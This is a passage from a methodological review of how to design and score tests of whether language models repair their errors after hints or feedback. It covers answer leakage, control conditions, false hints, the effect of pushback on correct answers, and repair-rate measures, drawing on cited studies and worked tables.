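Poor feedback was much more common on MMLU Pro and TriviaQA, where GPT-4.1 mini had only the final answer, than on GPQA and AIME, where it also had a worked solution. Whoever writes disclosures for a hint test should also have a worked solution.

Two people independently classified 50 errors from each task. o4-mini's labels matched theirs 96% of the time, which is good agreement, compared with 78% for GPT-4.1 mini. However, some of the groups were tiny. The GPQA figures for Claude with extended thinking are consistent with just seven failures, six of one kind and one of the other. The 50 AIME errors must include several from the same problem. The classifier also received only the first five rounds of each exchange.

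"Resistance" here means that the model failed to use clear, accurate feedback. Despite the name, the category includes models that tried to follow the feedback but lacked the ability. In one example, Llama 4 Scout had to find the probability that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the centre than to any corner. It answered 1/4 instead of the correct 1/2 because it assumed that the region closer to the centre is a smaller rectangle. The feedback identified this assumption as the mistake and explained that the region's boundaries are slanted lines. Scout acknowledged the point, but then described the region as a square and answered 1/4 again.

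In another example, Scout kept answering that wheat began the Third Agricultural Revolution (the Green Revolution). The feedback implied that another cereal came first, but didn't name it or give evidence. Historians usually trace the Green Revolution to wheat breeding in Mexico, so Scout had good reason to keep its answer. A test that counts this as a failure to accept correction relies on a questionable answer key.

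Asking the models did not help explain the failures. More than 95% of the time they replied that they understood the feedback, and more than 96% of the time that they would update their view, but they often repeated the mistake. A hint test should therefore score only the revised answer.

Jiang and colleagues tested several possible causes. To measure confidence, they sampled 50 answers to each question after the model had received feedback, grouped the identical ones, and calculated the semantic entropy

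$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the estimated probability of answer $i$. If every sample gives the same answer, $H$ is 0. If two answers are equally likely, $H$ is about 0.69. At low entropy, feedback repaired almost none of the failures, and at high entropy it repaired 40% to 80%.

In an earlier version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues list overconfidence among the causes they ruled out, but in the published abstract they conclude that high confidence predicts resistance. The entropy results support the published conclusion, but they don't show that confidence causes resistance, because repeating the same wrong answer after feedback itself produces low entropy.

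The other explanations had less support. Models were no more resistant on questions about famous subjects, which probably appeared more often in their training data. Scout was no more resistant on longer calculations either, as it improved more on six-digit multiplications than on five-digit ones. The three Llama models also got stuck on mostly different questions. Of the 29 GPQA questions that at least one of them never solved, only two went unsolved by all three.

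Making the models' answers more random with each round helped very little. It helped more to draw 25 answers, discard any the model had already tried, and pick one of the rest at random. On multiple-choice questions, this is close to eliminating wrong options automatically, so part of the gain doesn't require the model to understand the feedback.

A newer comparison shows how much larger models can repair without a disclosure. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) measured how often a large and a small model fixed a flawed response with and without the user's feedback:

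| Flawed responses | Model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Large | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Artificial | Small | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Naturally occurring | Large | 70% | 89% |
| Naturally occurring | Small | 26% | 53% |

Feedback helped both models, especially the small one. But the large model fixed most of the flaws without feedback, so its 95.6% with feedback greatly overstates how much the feedback helped.

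### When the hint contains the answer

Zhao, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *INTERFEEDBACK*, used the strongest disclosure as the last of three hint levels. They tested four models that accept images, all now old, on 120 tasks, 80 of them visual logic puzzles. A trained person wrote the hints. Level 1 was a short description that led towards the answer, level 2 was a longer explanation, and level 3 gave the correct answer with a detailed explanation. Their percentages convert into these numbers of problems:

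| Model | Wrong at first | Repaired at level 1 | Repaired at level 2 | Repaired at level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 81 | 30 | 16 | 35 |
| Claude 3.5 | 62 | 23 | 19 | 20 |
| OpenAI o1 | 64 | 25 | 12 | 27 |
| GPT-4o | 74 | 31 | 19 | 24 |

The repairs in each row add up to all of the model's failures, so every model got every remaining problem right once it had the answer. Gemini's 35 repairs at level 3 are the 35 problems it could not solve after two explanations. Counting them as successful corrections would rank Gemini highest at level 3 because it did worst at the first two levels.

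Zhao and colleagues gave the answer at level 3 because most of their questions had four options, so a model that had already given three wrong answers could find the right one by elimination. They saw o1 do something like this in one of two runs on the same question with identical hints, when it tried all three wrong options before the right one. They wanted level 3 to test whether a model could explain the answer, but the correction rate does not measure the explanation.

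They also removed the answer from the level 3 hint and report that models still failed. Their evidence is a single example, which isn't enough to estimate a repair rate. A better test would use all the problems left after level 2 and include the answer in the hint for a random half of them.

In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues had leading models write explanations for ten smaller ones, using only problems that the explaining model had solved itself. Explanations from GPT-4o doubled LLaVA-OneVision's repair rate on visual mathematics problems, from 18.0% with a bare "incorrect" to 36.2%. But explanations from Gemini 1.5 Flash lowered MiniCPM-V's rate from 25.4% to 16.6%. Being able to solve a problem evidently doesn't guarantee a useful hint, so a designer should check disclosures for accuracy before using them, except for hints made false deliberately as a control.

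### Hints that small models write for themselves

Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, asked whether a model that knows the right answer can work out what it had needed to know. They tested eight small open-weight models on five sets of mathematics and reasoning questions:

1. The model answered the questions, and a program picked out the wrong answers.
2. For each of these, the model saw its own reasoning, its wrong answer and the correct one, and wrote a hint of one to three sentences that did not contain the answer.
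3. If the hint leaked the answer, the model had to write another, up to three attempts in all. If they all leaked, the program masked the answer.
4. The model answered the original question again with the hint attached.

Accuracy rose by only 4.4 percentage points on average. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan call this a sufficiency test. They argue that a model that can't diagnose its mistake when shown the correct answer is unlikely to do so without it. Gains tended to be smaller when hints were longer, and many of the long hints contained repetition or invented details.

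The 4.4-point gain is measured over all questions, so the share of failures repaired depends on the model's starting accuracy. That share would be 22% for a model that started at 80% and about 7% for one that started at 40%.

As a control, the models were told only that their answer was wrong, and then answered again. Their scores rose by 2.45 points on average. Half of the total gain came from one of the five datasets, which asks whether a sentence about sport is plausible. That question has only two possible answers, so telling a model that its answer is wrong reveals the right one. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the average gain was about one point.

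The difference between 4.4 and 2.45 can't be credited to the content of the hints alone, however. Models given the retry prompt were told that their earlier answer was wrong and were asked for only the final answer. Models with a hint reasoned step by step, and they weren't necessarily told that they had failed, because the instructions for writing hints forbade any verdict on the earlier answer.

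The argument from sufficiency also has a gap, because a model might understand its mistake but be unable to write a useful hint without stating the answer. Letting the model revise its solution after seeing the correct answer would not show whether it understood the mistake, because it could work backwards from the answer. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan limit their conclusions to small models.

### Detecting answer leakage

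The simplest leak detector searches the hint for the answer. Jangra and Muresan compared this method with reports from people who had used their hints. When the search flagged a leak, people agreed 83% of the time, but it found fewer than 8% of the leaks they reported. It missed the hint "It is the first element on the periodic table" for a question about which atom the Bohr model works for. A language model used as a judge found 18% of the leaks, and about three quarters of its warnings were false alarms.

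The automatic leakage score in *HintEval* (2025), a toolkit for writing and scoring hints, did better. Its ranking of hints correlated moderately with human ratings (0.53, where 1 is an identical ranking). Both of the toolkit's datasets showed the trade-off between information and leakage that Jangra and Muresan had found, so a designer can't expect to remove all the leakage from a strong disclosure and has to measure it.

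*LeanTutor* (Patel, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) describes a tutor that combines a language model with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. For 21 faulty proofs in elementary arithmetic, the tutor identified the error, gave a guiding hint or question, and stated the next step. People rated each kind of help separately for leakage, on a scale where 5 means no leakage. The error descriptions averaged 4.5, the hints 4.4 and the next steps 1.1. It therefore seems possible to tell someone what is wrong with a proof while disclosing very little of the solution.

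The next steps from a plain language model without the proof checker seemed to leak less of the answer, with a score of 2.2, but they also scored lower for accuracy, at 2.8 against 3.7. A wrong step gives away less of the answer, so leakage scores are hard to interpret without accuracy scores. Each proof had only one rater, so the study has no measure of how well raters agree. Patel and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as a judge but discarded its scores because they did not match the human ones.

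A more direct method is to test whether someone could find the answer from the hint alone. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) did this for hints about pictures. One set of models received only the four answer options, and another also received the hint. Neither set received the picture or the question, so if the hint improved the guesses, it must have contained information about the answer. The researchers also read 100 hints and found none that revealed the correct option.

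For F2, the tester could start a fresh session and give the model the faulty machine and the hint, but not the definition of L. Given the hint "On `a`, P must go to A", any competent model would produce the right machine. The misconception hint might also be enough, because L can be worked out from F2 and the rule that the two `b`s must be adjacent. If the model repairs F2 nearly as often without the definition as with it, its success after the hint is only weak evidence that it can read the expression.

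### Testing whether the repair generalises

A model can also repair F2 and keep the misconception. A hint test can check for this by borrowing the post-test from dynamic testing and posing a new problem that invites the same mistake. Swapping `a` and `b` in L would be too easy, since the model could rename the letters in its repaired machine. A better problem is

$$(b+ab+aab)^*aaa(a+b)^*,$$

which matches every string that contains `aaa`. The correct machine has four states and returns to the start when a `b` interrupts a run of `a`s. A model that still ignores adjacency would count three `a`s anywhere and accept `aaba`.

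A model could pass this problem by adopting a blanket rule that repeated letters must always be adjacent. A second problem can expose that:

$$aa^*ba^*b(a+b)^* + bb^*a(a+b)^*$$

Here the two `b`s in the left half can have `a`s between them, so F2 is the correct machine. A model that copies its repaired machine or applies the blanket rule will get this problem wrong. A model that still has the misconception would probably solve this problem but fail the one about `aaa`, so only success on both problems suggests that it now reads such expressions correctly.

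The tester has to pose the new problems in the same conversation, because a stateless call would not include the repair. The tester also needs to measure how often the model solves them without having seen F2 or any hint. If it solves the `aaa` problem 75% of the time in a fresh session and 80% of the time after repairing F2, the repair made little difference.

The strength of the disclosure affects what the new problems measure. The misconception hint leaves the rule about adjacent letters in the conversation, so the model only has to apply it again. The correction gives only the instruction to send P to A. If the model then solves both new problems, which it could not solve before, it has probably worked out the rule for itself.

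## Order of hints and control conditions

A model that repairs F2 after a location hint might also have repaired it without one. The tester needs a comparison to measure the hint's effect, and the order of the hints determines which comparisons are possible.

In a sequential design, the model receives the same series of hints for every failed problem, stopping once it corrects its error. Shelat and colleagues ran their three stages this way. In a randomised design, the tester randomly assigns each failed problem to one hint or to a no-hint retry, and the model makes one new attempt.

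### What retries produce without any help

Suppose the hints have no effect at all, and every new attempt succeeds with probability $p$ whatever the hint says. At stage $k$ the model then repairs a share $p(1-p)^{k-1}$ of all its failures, and after $n$ stages a share $(1-p)^n$ remains. With $p = 0.25$, 100 failures would go like this on average:

| Hint stage | Failures entering | Repaired | Left |
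|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| Error location | 75 | 18.75 | 56.25 |
| Explicit disclosure | 56.25 | 14.06 | 42.19 |

The model only had three more tries, each with the same chance of success, but the results look like a graded response to help. Someone who read the stages as diagnoses would wrongly conclude that the model had misread a quarter of the problems, reasoned incompletely on another 19%, and could not keep its answer consistent on many of the rest.

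In this null model, the conditional repair rate is 25% at every stage. Some published results come close to a constant rate. With useless hints and a constant success rate of 41.7%, the three stages would repair 41.7%, 24.3% and 14.2% of the initial failures, each within four percentage points of Grok-4.1's actual share on medium problems. The hints may still have helped Grok-4.1, because stronger hints could have offset the greater difficulty of the remaining problems. GPT-5.1's results on medium problems do not fit the null model, because its repair rate rose from 10% of the problems entering the first stage to 18% at the second and 49% at the third.

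Repetition alone can help a model correct many more of its errors. In Li's experiment, GPT-3.5 corrected more than twice as many errors with up to three rounds of checking and re-solving as with one revision without a hint.

### What only a randomised design can estimate

Failed problems also differ in how easily a retry fixes them. Suppose that half of the failures are slips, which any new attempt repairs 80% of the time, with or without a hint. The other half are misreadings, which only the explicit disclosure can repair, and then only 30% of the time. The two designs would give these percentages of repaired problems:

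| Design | No hint | Counterexample | Error location | Explicit disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential (stage share) | – | 40 | 8 | 16.6 |
| Randomised (one attempt each) | 40 | 40 | 40 | 55 |

In the sequential results, counterexamples seem to be the most effective hint because they come first, and most of the slips disappear at that stage. In the randomised design, each condition gets the same mixture of slips and misreadings. There, the disclosure adds 15 percentage points to the no-hint rate, and the other two hints, including counterexamples, add nothing.

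A randomised design can also show whether a location hint works by itself. In a sequential test, any model that receives the location hint has already seen counterexamples and failed again, so the tester cannot separate the effects of the two hints.

The sequential design is useful for measuring how much of a given series of hints a model needs before it succeeds. It is more informative if the tester assigns half of the failed problems to a parallel series of retries without hints. The tester can then compare the total number of problems corrected in each group by the end of each stage. Comparing only the problems that reach the third stage would be misleading, because different kinds of problems have dropped out of the two groups by then.

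Randomly assigning failures to conditions requires many failures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 25% to 40%, a tester needs about 150 failures in each condition, or 600 for three hints and a no-hint retry. GPT-5.1 failed only about 143 of the 180 unseen automata problems. But a language model, unlike a child, carries no memory into a new session, so the tester can run every condition several times on the same failed answer and compare the conditions problem by problem.

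### Hints that build on one another

Each hint in a series should contain everything in the previous one and add something. For F2, the series could be:

1. "Your machine wrongly accepts `abab`."
2. "Your machine wrongly accepts `abab`. One of the two transitions out of P is wrong."
3. "Your machine wrongly accepts `abab`. One of the two transitions out of P is wrong. On `a`, P must go to A."

The difference between the repair rates for the second and third hints then estimates the value of the correction. If the second hint left out `abab`, the model would gain a location but lose a string to test its repair on, so a drop in the repair rate could come from the missing string. Shelat and colleagues' printed prompts for L have this problem.

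More information may still not mean more success. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hint Tuning*, used a very fine series of hints. They took long solutions by one model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, and cut them into episodes wherever the model stopped to check or reconsider. They then gave the first $k$ episodes to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a related model that reasons more briefly, and looked for the smallest $k$ that led to the right answer:

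$$K^* = \min\{k : M(x \oplus e_{1:k}) = y\}$$

Here $M$ is the model that receives the hint, $x$ is the problem, $e_{1:k}$ is the first $k$ episodes, and $y$ is the correct answer. $K^*$ is called the minimum effective hint.

Only 25% to 32% of the competition mathematics problems stayed solved as more episodes were added to the hint. On the rest, the model failed again at some higher hint level. Fan and colleagues suggest that later episodes can distract the model and that a few key steps matter more than the hint's length.

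Chance could explain part of this. A model that succeeded 90% of the time at every level would have about a 65% chance of failing at least once over ten further levels. The hints were also taken from a model's own reasoning, which can contain mistakes, so carefully written hints might work better.

The search for $K^*$ is a sequential design with many stages. If a model had a 5% chance of solving a problem on each try and the hints did nothing, it would still succeed at least once in 25 tries about 72% of the time. The tester would then wrongly record the hint given before that success as the minimum effective hint.

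A sequential test stops at the first success, so it cannot show whether the model would have failed with a stronger hint. To check, the tester can restart some of the corrected problems from the original wrong answer in a new session and give the next stronger hint.

### One conversation or a fresh start

The tester can give all the hints in one conversation, or start a new session at each stage and include the problem, the failed answer and every hint so far. Long conversations can lower performance by themselves. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) describes how models do far worse when a user supplies the details of a task over several turns than when the user gives them all at once. Even frontier models show this gap. The paper's training method restored models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to 92–100% of their single-turn performance.

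According to *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026), Laban and colleagues measured a 39% drop in performance in such conversations and blamed it mainly on models answering too early. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) tested whether deleting the model's earlier replies and keeping only the user's messages would help on school mathematics problems. This recovered part of the lost performance, and the models had often been confused by their own earlier replies.

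A hint test differs from these experiments because the model has the whole problem from the start. But every hint conversation contains at least one early wrong answer, which is the explanation given in those studies for poor performance, and after three stages it contains three. A low repair rate at the last stage could therefore come partly from the accumulated wrong answers.

Starting a new conversation avoids this and lets the tester decide exactly what differs between conditions. The prompt must then include the failed answer. Adding a condition without the failed answer would show whether seeing it helps the model or makes it more likely to repeat its mistake. A continuing conversation is still better for predicting how a model will do with a user who gives one hint after another.

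### The control conditions

For F2, a set of conditions could look like this. Except where the table says otherwise, every prompt contains the problem and F2.

| Condition | Text or change | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| No-hint retry | "Write a machine for this problem." | Measure the effect of another attempt |
| Bare verdict | "This machine is wrong." | Measure the effect of knowing that there is an error |
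| Advice to check | "Trace several strings through the machine before you answer." | Measure the effect of a request for care |
| True hint | "This machine wrongly accepts `abab`." | Measure the effect of the information |
| False hint | "The transition out of A on `b` is wrong." | See whether the model follows any hint |
| Correct answer | The correct machine replaces F2 | See whether hints damage good answers |
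| Another author | "A student built this machine." | See whether the model treats its own errors differently |

All conditions should allow the same number of attempts and the same length of reply.

### Retrying when the model repeats itself

A no-hint retry is difficult to use as a control at temperature 0, the setting in the automata study, because the same prompt usually produces the same wrong answer. A hint changes the prompt, which can change the answer even if the hint's content is useless, so the comparison would favour the hint.

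The simplest solution is to use a higher temperature in every condition and make several attempts per problem. Some providers do not let users set the temperature, but their models' outputs often vary enough by default.

If the temperature has to stay at 0, the tester can vary the prompt without adding information about the error. For F2, the tester could rename the states, reorder the rows in the transition table, or reword the instructions. If three of ten variants lead to a correct machine, the no-hint repair rate for F2 is 30%. The hint conditions should use the same ten variants.

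A model that solves a problem 40% of the time will often fail it once by bad luck, and a retry will often succeed. The model would fail five independent attempts in a row only about 8% of the time. Requiring five failures before a problem enters the test removes most of these unlucky cases, but the results then apply only to persistent failures.

Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (*Guessing Without Momentum*, 2026) measured how often a model recovers unaided. They studied Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. They took four plays in which the model had failed a level, restored the game and the conversation to a chosen point in each, and let the model continue ten times from that point. Without any help, it completed the level in 19 of the 40 continuations. If they had tried a useless fix once and compared the result only with the recorded failure,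 the fix would therefore have seemed to work almost half the time.

They used this method to test a cue about a colour that had appeared briefly on the board between the images shown to the model. In the game where they had first noticed the problem, the cue raised level completions from 9 of 20 to 17 of 20 at one point and from 4 of 10 to 7 of 10 at another. At three points in other games, the cue raised mentions of the colour from 9 of 30 continuations to 29 of 30, but the model completed the level 14 times in each condition, so a model can evidently take up a hint without getting closer to a solution.

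### Knowing only that the answer is wrong

The September 2026 study *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* separated the effect of a bare verdict from the effect of more informative feedback. A model planted errors in good answers, for example by swapping a cause with its effect or deleting a crucial step. It also wrote three strengths of feedback for each error. The weakest was a remark such as "Nope", the next named the problem, and the strongest gave the fix. Each revision started afresh from the faulty answer with one kind of feedback or none. These are the percentages of errors fixed:

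| Model | No feedback | Bare verdict | Problem named | Fix given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3 | 89.7 | 92.8 | 95.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.2 | 59.5 | 65.9 | 80.8 |

The study's main text gives lower figures for Qwen3-8B than the table does and does not explain the difference. By the table's figures, about a third of each model's total gain came from the bare verdict. If a test compared the strongest hint only with no feedback, the entire gain would appear to come from the hint's content.

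The two middle columns come from 400 answers per model and the outer ones from 2,000, so small differences between neighbouring columns are uncertain. In a separate breakdown for Gemini, the repair rate for swapped causes fell from 84.8% to 79.6% with the bare verdict, though this could be chance.

The prompt without feedback asked the model to improve the answer without indicating that the answer was wrong, which makes it a good no-hint retry. By contrast, Jiang and colleagues' binary condition always told the model that it had failed.

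The study also found that Gemini's revisions fixed more errors with feedback than without it. Yet when a judge model had to choose the better of the two revisions, it chose the one written without feedback 37.8% of the time and the one written with feedback 27.2% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. In the 205 cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the error, the judge chose that revision just 54.6% of the time. Testers using hints should therefore check whether the error is gone, not which answer looks better.

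### Advice to check

A hint may also work by making the model more careful. To test this, the tester can add a control condition with general advice to check the answer, about as long as the real hint but with nothing specific to the error.

Aioanei and colleagues included this control in the November 2026 game study. They chose moments at which the model had misread or overlooked evidence that was already available to it, and sampled batches of 16 replies. The model received the original request unchanged, the request with five sentences of advice to check, or the request with a computed note that stated the missed fact. They counted how often its next step matched the step in a successful play:

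| Game and missed fact | Unchanged | Advice to check | Fact stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR25, a control changes the object | 14 of 16 | 12 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| R11L, a click places the piece | 15 of 32 | 3 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| FT09 level 2, an error in one cell | 2 of 32 | 0 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| FT09 level 1, a pattern misread as matching | 7 of 48 | 1 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| TU93, a move from the successful play | 3 of 32 | 2 of 16 | 4 of 16 |

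Stating the fact clearly helped in three of the five situations. In AR25 the model usually found the right step without being told the fact, and in TU93 stating it made little difference. The advice to check never clearly helped, and in R11L the model did worse with it. These results concern a single next step, and the count excluded any other good moves.

The wording of a true fact also mattered. In another situation, two computed descriptions of the action that ended a level changed none of 32 replies, while a human-written note that directly addressed the model's mistaken claim changed 10 of 16. An accurate hint can therefore fail because the model does not connect it with its own error.

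The better next steps did not lead to clearly higher scores over whole games. Aioanei and colleagues combined such notes with other aids, including suggested test actions and an option to reset, and ran 975 plays with this package and 975 without. The average score was 19.19 with the package and 18.84 without, a difference of 0.35 with a standard error of 0.67, which is compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain of about 1.7 points. Most of the difference came from two games that they had used to develop the package. Because the package included several kinds of help, the result does not show how the notes alone would affect a whole game.

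Advising a model to check its answer can do harm. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, found that asking older models to review their answers without outside feedback could make them waver between answers, even on simple factual questions. Repeating the question in the prompt reduced the problem, so if the hint condition repeats the question, the control should too.

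Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, compared vague guidance with none. They gave OpenAI's o3-mini, now an old model, 26 programming tasks that it had failed. In the guided condition, the prompt named the type of problem in the model's reasoning, such as incomplete handling of unusual inputs. In the unguided condition, the model saw only the task and its original reasoning. The model fixed one task in each condition.

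They concluded that self-correction was effective, partly because human raters rated the revised reasoning highly. But 25 of the 26 tasks still failed in each condition. One success in 26 is compatible with a true repair rate anywhere from nearly zero to about 20%, so the experiment was too small to show whether the guidance helped. The control still mattered because, without the unguided condition, the one guided repair could easily have been credited to the guidance.

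### False hints

A model that follows every hint will do well when the hints are true. False hints test whether it checks them against the problem. For example, if a tester falsely says that F2's transition out of A on `b` is wrong, a careful model can trace `abb`, see that the transition is needed, and look for the error elsewhere.

Models do not always use what they know. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models objected to false statements less often in an ordinary request for information than when asked to verify the same statements. The gap was smaller for Qwen 3.5 than for the other models. Models also objected less often when the prompt attributed a statement to a textbook than when it attributed the statement to a friend. A hint from "the official checker" could therefore have more influence than the same hint from "another student", so every condition should name the same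 source.

In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models medical tests, presenting the possible answers one at a time over several turns. This reduced the models' accuracy, and their tendency to withhold an answer when the suggestion was wrong, by up to 30% on average. Models that had first declined to answer switched to correct and incorrect suggestions at nearly the same rate, up to 50%. If a model responded this similarly to true and false hints in a hint test, a repair after a true hint would show that it follows suggestions, but would be little evidence that it can correct errors.

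False hints can be more persuasive than a bare suggestion. *Who Flips?* (2026) had models write arguments for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. In a new session, seven frontier models answered the same questions, and each correct answer was followed by an argument for a wrong option. The experiment varied the argument's length, its stated source and the model that wrote it. A hint test could borrow this design by pairing each true explanation of F2's error with an equally long and confident false one.

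### Hints on correct answers

A standard hint test cannot detect good answers that hints would spoil, because only wrong answers receive hints.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both effects with small open models. After each answer to a multiple-choice question, the model received the same challenge, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", whether it had been right or wrong. The table shows how often it abandoned right answers and repaired wrong ones, and how its accuracy changed:

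| Model and test | Reply limit (tokens) | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers repaired | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B, ARC-Challenge | 1,024 | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

If $a$ is the accuracy before the challenge, $c$ the share of wrong answers repaired and $k$ the share of right answers abandoned, the change in accuracy is

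$$\Delta = (1-a)c - ak.$$

The challenge helps on average when $a < c/(c+k)$. For OLMo on ARC-Challenge, this break-even point was 74.2%. The model started at 76.6%, so it lost slightly more than it gained, though the loss could be due to chance. When a hint test includes only wrong answers, $a$ is zero and the formula reduces to $\Delta = c$, which can't be negative.

With four options, a model that switched at random from a wrong answer would pick the right one a third of the time. When it had room to reason, Qwen3-4B changed at least 43% of its wrong answers and under 14% of its right ones, so it could partly tell them apart. The two models in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) did much worse. Under pushback, they replaced 41.8% and 43.1% of their right answers with wrong ones and corrected only about 13% of their wrong ones. At those rates, a challenge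 would raise accuracy only if the model started with less than about 24% of its answers right. Both models have under two billion parameters, and larger ones may resist pushback better.

With a reply limit of 96 tokens, the Qwen models in Lee's study often had no room to finish their reasoning, and most of the repairs disappeared. Hint prompts that allow only the finished transition table, like those in the automata study, could hide repairs in the same way, at least for models that do not reason before they reply.

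For automata, the tester can word a hint so that it is true whichever machine the model is shown. For example, the hint "The string `abab` is not in the language" can accompany either F2, which accepts `abab`, or the correct machine, which rejects it. If half of the machines shown with such a hint are correct, the hint no longer reveals that there is an error. The model has to trace the string, then repair the machine if it is F2 and leave it alone if it is correct.

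### The same error from another author

Models may judge their own work differently from someone else's. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested this by placing the same error, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. Tsui defined the blind spot as one minus the ratio of the success rate for errors in the model's reply to the success rate for errors in the user's message. If these rates were 20% and 60%, the blind spot would be $1 - 20/60$, or 67%.

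The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning. It was small and sometimes negative in reasoning models, so it may matter little for current models that reason before answering. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot of the 14 models by 89.3% on average. "Wait" contains no information about the error, so almost any interruption might prompt some models to look again. A no-hint retry should therefore include a neutral sentence in place of the hint.

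These errors were artificial. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them in a user's message. The models then caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, which Tsui treats as a minimum for the share they had the knowledge to catch. But some of the catches might have come from having another chance. Tsui selected only errors that the models had missed the first time, and did not test a second attempt with the error still in the model's own reply.

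Tsui limits the conclusion to the role in the conversation, not authorship, because moving an error from the model's reply to the user's message also changes the error's position and gives the model a new turn to respond. For F2, the tester can keep the machine in the same place in the user's message and change only its label, from "your earlier answer" to "a student's answer". Any difference in the repair rate would then come from the stated author.

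## Scoring the results

Suppose a model fails $N$ problems at first. When hint stage $i$ begins, $n_i$ of them are still unsolved, and the model repairs $r_i$ of these at that stage. Four measures describe how the test went:

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Stage share | $s_i = r_i / N$ | Share of all initial failures repaired at this stage |
| Conditional repair rate | $c_i = r_i / n_i$ | Share repaired among the problems that reached this stage |
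| Final unsolved share | $u = 1 - (s_1 + s_2 + \dots)$ | Share of initial failures still wrong after the last hint |
| Hint effect | $h = R_{\text{hint}} - R_{\text{retry}}$ | Share repaired with the hint, minus the share repaired on a no-hint retry |

The automata study had no control condition, so nobody can calculate its hint effects. Its published stage shares are enough to calculate the conditional rates, though, because

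$$c_i = \frac{s_i}{1 - s_1 - \dots - s_{i-1}}.$$

On medium problems, GPT-5.1 corrected 10.13% of its failures after the first hint, 16.10% after the second and 36.17% after the third. All the failures reached the first hint, 89.87% reached the second and 73.77% reached the third. Among the failures that reached each hint, the correction rates were therefore 10.1%, 16.10/89.87 = 17.9% and 36.17/73.77 = 49.0%.

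### Two readings of the same results

The same calculation for all three models on medium problems gives these percentages:

| Model | Measure | First hint | Second hint | Final hint | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Stage share | 10.1 | 16.1 | 36.2 | 37.6 |
| | Conditional rate | 10.1 | 17.9 | 49.0 | |
| Grok-4.1 | Stage share | 39.2 | 27.7 | 13.3 | 19.8 |
| | Conditional rate | 39.2 | 45.5 | 40.2 | |
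| Gemini-2.5 | Stage share | 49.1 | 12.5 | 12.4 | 26.0 |
| | Conditional rate | 49.1 | 24.5 | 32.2 | |

Grok's stage shares fell with each hint, mainly because fewer problems reached the later stages. Its conditional rates hardly changed, so the falling shares are little evidence that later hints were less useful.

The gap between the models also depends on the measure. The final hint's stage share is almost three times as high for GPT-5.1 as for Grok, but the conditional rates are closer, at 49% and 40%. This is because about three quarters of GPT-5.1's failures reached the final hint, compared with a third of Grok's.

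Stage shares are the right measure for totals, such as how many failures would remain if the hints stopped after the second stage. Conditional rates are better for judging performance at a single stage, but neither measures the hint effect.

### Comparing models that failed different problems

Repair rates can rank models in the wrong order, because each model is scored on its own failures. Suppose two models try the same 100 problems, and the weaker one fails every problem that the stronger one fails, plus 40 easier ones:

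| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at once | 20 | 60 |
| Failed at first | 80 | 40 |
| Repaired with hints | 40 (50%) | 16 (40%) |
| Repaired among the 40 that both failed | 10 (25%) | 16 (40%) |
| Solved in the end | 60 | 76 |

The weaker model has the higher repair rate only because 40 of its failures were problems that the stronger model had already solved. On the problems that both failed, the stronger model repairs more.

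Something similar may have happened in Li's mathematics experiment, where DeepSeek repaired a smaller share of its errors than Claude 3 Haiku did. If both models had revised only their wrong answers, DeepSeek would have finished with 95.0% of the problems right and Claude with 79.0%. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* had GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repair their own programs on four benchmarks, and found that recovery depended overwhelmingly on the task.

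One way to make the comparison fairer is to score models only on problems that all of them failed. However, two models may have made different errors on the same problem. The shared set also shrinks as more strong models are added.

Planted errors let every model start from the same faulty machine, though that machine may be easier or harder to repair than the model's own. It should also appear in the same place for every model, because Tsui measured a blind spot for errors in a model's own reply. On one set of mathematics problems, models used 179.5% more words that often precede a correction, such as "Wait" and "But", when the error was in the user's message than when it was in their own reply.

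A third option is to report accuracy over all problems, before and after the hints. This best measures how many problems a model ends up solving, but it mostly reflects how many it solved on the first try. DeepSeek's accuracy after hints was 95.0%, and 94.0 points of that came from its first answers.

Generalised linear mixed models can estimate the difficulty of each problem together with the ability of each language model. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, applies them to benchmark results. For this to work, several language models must have attempted enough of the same problems under the same conditions.

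### What happens to the right answers

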